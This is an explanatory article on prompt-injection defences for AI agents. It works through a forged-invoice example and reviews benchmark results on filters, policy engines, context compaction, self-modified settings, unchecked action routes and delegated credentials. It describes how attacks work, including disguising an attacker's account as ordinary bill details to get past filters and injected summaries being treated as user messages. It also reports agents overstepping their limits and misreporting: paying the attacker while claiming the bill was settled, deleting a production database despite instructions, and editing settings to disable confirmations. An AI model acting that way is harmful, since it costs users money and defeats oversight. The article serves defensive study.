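In the AutoDojo tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often when the user had left even the choice of action to a document. Filters for injected instructions didn't remove this difference. When the attacker adapted to the PIGuard filter on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time for fully specified requests and 54.2% for the most open ones.

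One of their examples closely resembles the false Harlow Paper invoice. A user asked an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The standard attack put an instruction in the bill, and PIGuard removed it. The adapted version presented the attacker's account as the bill's ordinary payment details, with a notice that the destination had changed. PIGuard let the whole bill through because no sentence in it looked like an instruction. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

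The figures for the most open requests are imprecise because they come from only four of the 57 user tasks. A second benchmark had 12 tasks with such requests and showed the same pattern in its coding and shopping tasks, but not in its everyday ones. In the everyday tasks, attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66% of the time for every kind of request. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent read similar outside content in all the everyday tasks, however precise the request was.

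Some designers of outside defences exclude vague requests. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) excludes "pay the bill" when there are several invoices, because a program can't check an action against a request that doesn't specify which invoice to pay. The agent could ask the user, but the reply has to come through a channel the attacker can't write to. In *ASPI* (2026), Sehwag, Shan and colleagues put the attacker's text in the answer to an agent's question, and the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3 model rose from 1.8% to 34.0%.

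### Which rules a program can apply

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) separates two properties of a policy that people often confuse. Its definition can be strict or fuzzy, and its enforcement can be hard or soft. Hard enforcement is deterministic, such as a program checking a list, while soft enforcement relies on a model, which may make mistakes. A list of forbidden words is a strict policy that a program can apply, but "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a model to interpret it.

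Baracaldo, of IBM Research, recommends hard enforcement wherever a policy's definition allows it and accepts soft enforcement for the rest. The mistake is merely asking the model to follow a strict policy, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. "Do not delete this database" is a strict policy that ordinary access controls could have enforced.

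The owner of the firm could sort the rules for the bookkeeping assistant in the same way:

| Rule | Definition | What can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only registered accounts | Strict | A program with the supplier register |
| Pay only for goods that arrived | Strict, if the warehouse records deliveries | A program with the delivery records |
| Accept a new account only after a phone call | Strict | A program that holds the payment, and a person who calls |
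| Query any invoice that looks odd | Fuzzy | A model or a person |
| Describe the month's payments fairly | Fuzzy | A model or a person |

How precise a rule can be depends partly on the firm's records. "Pay only reasonable prices" is vague, but a firm that keeps purchase orders can replace it with "pay no more than 5% above the order price". The new rule is easier to enforce but slightly wrong, because it blocks a genuine surcharge of 6% and allows a dishonest one of 4%.

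Strict rules can also include exceptions. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" policies in hospitals, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of another doctor's patient when denying access might be fatal. The exception works because the hospital defines who may use it and when. An exception for "urgent" payments would be much less safe if the assistant relied on an email to decide whether a payment was urgent.

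### Harm through permitted actions and words

Even a perfectly enforced rule can permit harmful actions. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that narrow permissions limit the damage after an attack but don't stop an attacker from steering an agent towards harmful actions within them. *Silent Egress* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose job includes making web requests. A sandbox offers little protection if the agent leaks data through such a request, because the tool is working as designed. It is difficult to determine whether the user's task or an injected instruction led to the request.

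For the bookkeeping assistant, the equivalent is a bill from a registered supplier for paper that never arrived. A stricter limit on the account or the amount wouldn't help much, but a delivery record would. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that restricting an agent's authority deals with only part of the problem if nobody also tracks how untrusted content influences the agent.

One way to use that influence is to send even minor actions to a person for approval once the agent has read something untrusted. Aljumaily and colleagues tried this in their simulation of a fully compromised agent. More checks on the arguments could not stop the harmful actions that got past their strictest outside check, because the policy permitted them. Review by a simulated person cut the share of episodes with such an action from 23.1% to 8.7%, but added about 0.57 approval requests per ordinary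 task. At that rate, an assistant that handles dozens of invoices would send many requests, and real people might review them less carefully than the simulation assumed.

A manipulated assistant can also do harm through text alone. It might tell the owner that it has verified Harlow Paper's new account, and the owner might then enter the account in the register. Many outside defences don't try to prevent this, because there is no tool call to stop. *Agent-Sentry* treats false summaries and phishing links in an agent's reply as out of scope, and *AttriGuard* (2026) does the same for cases such as an agent that writes a biased review of a scientific paper. A firm can protect the register by requiring a phone call before anyone, including the owner, edits it, but it has no comparable rule for a misleading summary of which suppliers are reliable.

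### Rules that block too much

Instructions from third parties are often legitimate. A shop's checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and a website may require a code it has just emailed. Every task in the *AgentDyn* benchmark (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes at least one helpful third-party instruction and requires the agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues count only six tasks that require such a change among the 97 in AgentDojo, so a defence can do well there by holding the agent to its first plan.

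The table gives their results for an agent running GPT-4o.

| Defence | Method | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools the request doesn't seem to need | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then uses a model to judge changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
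| CaMeL | Fixes the plan as a program | 0% | 0% |

Every defence that kept successful attacks below 5% also stopped the agent from completing a large share of its tasks, as Progent did on the same benchmark. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security score means very little here. PIGuard, which isn't a set of rules about actions, has the same problem because it can't distinguish a helpful instruction from a malicious one.

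The test put defences that rely on the user at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation. Without that instruction, the agents kept stopping to ask. A firm whose owner is willing to answer a few questions would lose less. CaMeL also needs detailed policies for each application, so Ma and colleagues left it out when they ran AutoDojo on these tasks.

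Training the model worked better on this benchmark. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of the tasks, while the original model completed 10.0%. Attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecAlign and 11.9% of the time against the original. But in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, where users had not authorized sending any messages, SecAlign sent one in response to 88.2% of the emails that claimed approval, compared with 54.0% for the original. Both results might occur because SecAlign acts more readily than the original, but neither experiment tested that.

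Rules can also block less if they use better evidence. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, describe a system from the group behind AutoDojo that sets a rule for each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment:

1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model reads the user's request and some trusted account facts. It decides where each sensitive value may come from.
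2. The permitted sources are the request itself, a sender or other source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, and records that outsiders can't edit.
3. While the agent works, software labels the origin of everything it reads.
4. Before a sensitive action, a program checks that the value appears in a permitted source. No language model takes part in this check.

ROPE doesn't fix the order of the agent's actions, so the agent can change its plan. On AgentDyn, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of its tasks with no defence, 36.7% with ROPE and 18.3% with DRIFT. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with ROPE. ROPE still blocked about a fifth of the work the agent could otherwise do, but this is a much better trade-off between security and completed tasks than the older systems offered.

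If the owner asked the assistant to pay Harlow Paper using the details in the supplier's latest email, ROPE could accept the new account from an authenticated message and reject it from a stranger using the supplier's name. The design assumes that attackers can't forge an authenticated sender. But someone who has taken over Harlow Paper's mailbox can send authenticated messages, so the owner would still have to phone the supplier to check the new account.

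## Whether the decision stays independent in practice

Suppose the owner phones Harlow Paper, learns that the supplier never changed banks, and tells the assistant to keep paying the account ending in 0442. A separate program checks each payment against what the owner said. The program's decisions are independent only if the assistant can't alter the rules, the information they use, or the step that blocks a payment. Running the check in separate software doesn't guarantee this. A manipulated assistant may still write some of the text the rules come from, edit the program's settings, or act in a way the program doesn't check. The program may also have a wrong record of who asked for what.

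### Rules that come from text the agent has handled

A language model can read only a limited amount at once. When a long session nears that limit, the application has a model summarize the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies how it affects systems such as Progent that derive a policy from the user's request.

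Claude Code inserts the compaction summary into the conversation as a user message, and so does Codex when it compacts on the user's own machine. This happened in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded in the two products. Progent treats the latest user message as the request, so after compaction it would treat a model's summary, which may include text from strangers' documents, as the user's own words.

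In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After context compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then derives a new policy that allows only one payment, to the attacker, and enforces that policy correctly.

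To separate the effect of the text from that of its position, Fei and colleagues took banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, summarized each session, and generated a new policy for the next request. In most conditions, the user's next message was only a request for the agent to continue.

| What followed the first task | Policies that allowed the attacker's payment |
|---|---|
| The user's message asking the agent to continue | 0 of 30 |
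| The user's original request, repeated | 0 of 30 |
| The summary, as a user message | 17 of 30 |
| The same summary, as a tool result | 0 of 28 |

The same text was harmless as a tool result but dangerous as a user message. Leaving the attacker's account number out of the summary helped, but it didn't always block payment to the attacker. Across the AgentDojo tests, 918 of 1,472 summaries omitted the attacker's account or address, and no policy derived from those summaries contained it. But some of the policies didn't restrict the payee at all, so 78 of 410 banking policies would still have allowed the payment.

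Newer models wrote more careful summaries. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the injection in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged a false account number that looked like ordinary data. In the test closest to the Harlow Paper case, a user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, and it contains a different account number. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent.

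The policy derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the policy, and in 59% when GPT-5.5 did. The policy derived from the user's own messages never allowed it. An agent running GPT-5.4 mini under the policy derived from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any system that has only the text and no record of who wrote it:

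chance of accepting a genuine account − chance of accepting a forged one ≤ TV

Here TV, the total variation distance used in Pant and colleagues' proof, measures the difference between genuine and forged records. If it is 0.1, a policy that accepts 95% of genuine records must also accept at least 85% of forged ones, however well the records are summarized.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof about two worlds with the same evidence is similar. In the rent test, however, the evidence existed, because the user had stated the right account and the application knew which messages came from the user. Compaction mixed those messages with everything else.

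The proposed remedy is a property called request integrity. After compaction, the model that writes the policy must receive every authenticated message from the user, unaltered and in order, or nothing at all. The developer may also choose to authenticate the outputs of trusted tools. The researchers built a gate that enforces this:

1. When the user sends a message, software attaches a cryptographic tag that nobody can forge without a secret key.
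2. At compaction, a trusted program copies the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete, ordered list. The agent still receives the summary.
3. Before Progent derives a policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If they are all correct, it passes on only the tagged messages. Otherwise, the new policy permits no tool calls.

The order and the count matter because an attacker could otherwise replay an old approval or leave out a later cancellation. The table gives results for 40 attacked sessions.

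| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

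The one attack that succeeded despite the gate also succeeded without compaction. In this test, relabelling the summary as a tool result worked about as well as the gate, but the policy then no longer reflects the user's earlier instructions. In the rent test, a policy based only on the latest message left the payee unrestricted in every session.

The study shows a weakness in a combination of systems that nobody is known to have deployed. Claude Code and Codex don't use Progent, so the researchers ran it separately and generated its policies from the products' summaries. They also had Progent derive a policy for each request, while its own integrations derive one per session. Later summaries can't affect a policy fixed at the start, but the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases with a fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 when the policy could change.

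Codex's actual reviewer did much better than the Progent combination. It approved the attacker's payment in 2 of 33 cases where the user had told the agent to follow a notice, and in none of 18 other cases. Since October 2026, OpenAI has also had the reviewer attribute summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

Request integrity protects only what the user has said. If the owner asks the assistant to pay whatever account is on the invoice, a forged invoice can still supply the account number. The five-line policy avoids the compaction problem because it takes the account from the supplier register, not from the conversation.

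### Settings the agent can change

The register helps only if the assistant can't edit it. If it is a spreadsheet in the folder where the assistant saves its reports, a manipulated assistant could add the account ending in 7731 and then make a payment that complies with every rule in the policy.

In 2025, injected text could make the coding agent GitHub Copilot change a settings file to turn off its own confirmation prompts and then run commands without asking the user, according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*. The researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft in June, and Microsoft fixed it in August.

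The official vulnerability record, CVE (2025), listed no known exploitation that August. According to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, the underlying fault was that the code editor saved an edit to disk before asking users whether to keep it, so a new setting could take effect before anyone reviewed it. GitHub reports that the editor stopped letting the agent edit files outside the project, and that the editor's developers were adding a confirmation step for sensitive files inside the project.

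Microsoft later disclosed that an attacker could bypass that protection. Other coding tools have had similar flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes versions of Claude Code whose sandbox could leave the agent's settings file unprotected. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) reported that injected instructions could make its Kiro editor write to files that the editor later runs automatically. Both developers have released fixed versions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel has also seen attacks in which an agent's output changed the limits of its own sandbox.

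These repeated faults suggest that asking for confirmation before certain edits is an unreliable fix. VS Code's current security guide warns that the confirmation step doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it.

The policy, the register and the settings are safer where the agent's account has no permission to write, because the agent then cannot change them, whichever tool it uses. This comes closer to the tamper-proofing that Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor. The restriction should cover every agent on the machine. Embrace The Red points out that developers often use several agents whose settings are stored in the same project, so a manipulated agent could loosen another's restrictions.

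Stored conversations need the same protection. Fei and colleagues compared their gate with a simpler filter, modelled on OpenAI's, that accepts every user message except those labelled as summaries. The two gave the same results while the conversation stayed inside one program. When the conversation passed through a file the agent could write to, the filter accepted messages that an attacker had copied into the file, while the gate rejected them. The gate still depends on keeping its secret keys from the agent, which could use them to forge the user's messages.

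### Actions that never reach the check

An action can also take effect without passing through the check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes from an agent's decision to its effect and eight ways of placing a check, including having none, and works out which routes each placement covers. One placement is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files and use the network.

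| Where the check is | Routes it always checks | Information it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | None |
| Gateway to remote tool servers | 1 | Full request |
| Same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | Full request |
| Gateway to remote and local tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 | Full request |
| Agent program's own permission system | 5 | Tool, arguments and session |
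| Permission system plus a gateway | 5 | Tool, arguments, session and full request |
| Policy engine inside the agent program | 5 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and processes |

The counts leave out routes whose coverage depends on the details of the setup. Toyoda and colleagues put Progent, CaMeL, FIDES and FORGE in the group of policy engines inside the agent program, based on their documentation. Five routes escape every placement outside the kernel:

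- A tool inside the agent program opens a file or network connection directly.
- The agent asks another program on the same machine to act or to pass on a request.
- The agent gives a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A background process keeps working after the command that started it has finished.
- A tool server sends a request back to the agent program.

An action taken through any of these five routes reaches none of the checks placed outside the kernel, so combining those checks doesn't help. For the bookkeeping assistant, the scheduler is an obvious concern, because a program might check the command that creates a scheduled job but never check the payment the job makes at midnight.

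The researchers ran all eight arrangements with a fixed set of 15 actions and no language model. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and they compared its record with the decisions each check logged. When they combined the agent program's permission system with a gateway, the checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check.

These runs covered only four of the 15 routes. Of the five that escape every check outside the kernel, the researchers tested only one, direct operations by a tool inside the agent program. Their conclusion about the other four is based on analysis of the designs. That analysis is plausible, since a check can't block a request it never receives. But the list of routes may be incomplete, because the researchers developed it in discussions with two AI models and haven't shown that it covers every route.

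The kernel's 13 routes are also a theoretical maximum. ActPlane, the kernel-level product in the test, checked seven of the 15 actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. It can check only the kinds of event it was built to intercept. A kernel check also has little information about what an action means. It could detect that the assistant had connected to the bank, but it could not read the payee or account number that the five-line policy needs.

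Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining checks at different layers, such as the agent program's permission system and a monitor in the kernel. For the invoices, a narrow credential would help more, because the bank can refuse a payment whichever route it took. The firm can also use the researchers' method and compare its bank statement with the log of authorization decisions. If a payment has no matching decision, something bypassed the check. This comparison finds the problem only after the money has gone, though, and a matching decision doesn't show that the policy should have allowed the payment.

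### Wrong facts about who asked

A check that receives every payment still depends on other software to identify the source of each request. Fei and colleagues found that the version they tested of smolagents, a framework for building agents, labels tool results as user messages by default. When they added Progent, all 16 policies in their banking test named the attacker's account, and 11 of the 16 attacks succeeded. Progent enforced its rules correctly, but the wrong label had caused the attacker's text to be treated as if it came from the user.

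A similar mistake can happen between agents. When Claude Code delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives the task as a user message, although the parent agent wrote it. If the bookkeeping assistant worked this way, an attacker's request could reach a sub-agent as if the owner had made it. Fei and colleagues observed this labelling in 78 sub-agent transcripts but haven't yet measured how often attackers could exploit it. As with compaction, the remedy is for software to record the source of a message when it arrives and keep that record attached.

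Agents that share a credential create a different problem. If the assistant and its sub-agents all use one password, the bank can't tell which of them is asking, so it can't apply a lower limit to the sub-agent that only searches the mailbox. A thief who copies the password can use it too. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) argue that a policy engine that accepts a stolen or overly broad credential will authorize the wrong party, even if it applies its rules correctly.

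Dantuluri and Sundi examined three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none had built-in limits on delegated authority. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent but only inspected the code of the other two. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gave partial protection. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers. More than 40% offered tools without checking who was calling, and all 119 servers that the survey tested for flaws in their use of OAuth, a common login standard, had at least one.

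Their remedy is a broker that issues a new credential each time one agent delegates to another. The new credential can only reduce the agent's authority:

sub-agent's authority ⊆ assistant's authority ⊆ owner's grant

As in Silverlock's design, each credential is short-lived and tied to its holder. It also records who delegated to whom. The broker checks it before every tool call, and cancelling one credential also cancels those derived from it.

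In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with a shared credential could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged credentials. These results show that the broker works as designed, but they are weak evidence about working agents because Dantuluri and Sundi sell a related product, built both the defence and the insecure system they compared it with, and used no live model.

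In one of their tests, a stolen credential worked when the thief could also present the victim's identity. The broker therefore depends on the system that issues identities, and the firm has to protect that system as well. Even a perfect record of delegation establishes only that the owner authorized the assistant and the assistant authorized its sub-agent, not that Harlow Paper owns the account ending in 7731.

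### Questions that test a claim of independence

A firm can put these questions to anyone who claims that a check is independent of the agent:

1. Who writes the rule, and from what? If a language model writes it, the firm should ask whether that model reads emails, documents or summaries that another model wrote.
2. What does the check read when it decides? For the account number, the owner's approval and the agent's identity, the firm should find out which system recorded each fact and whether the agent or an outsider could have changed it.
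3. Where does the action stop? The firm should list the other routes to the same effect, including scheduled jobs and sub-agents, and try an action it has forbidden through each of them.
4. Who can change the rule, the register, the settings and the keys? The firm can log in with the agent's own account and try to edit them.
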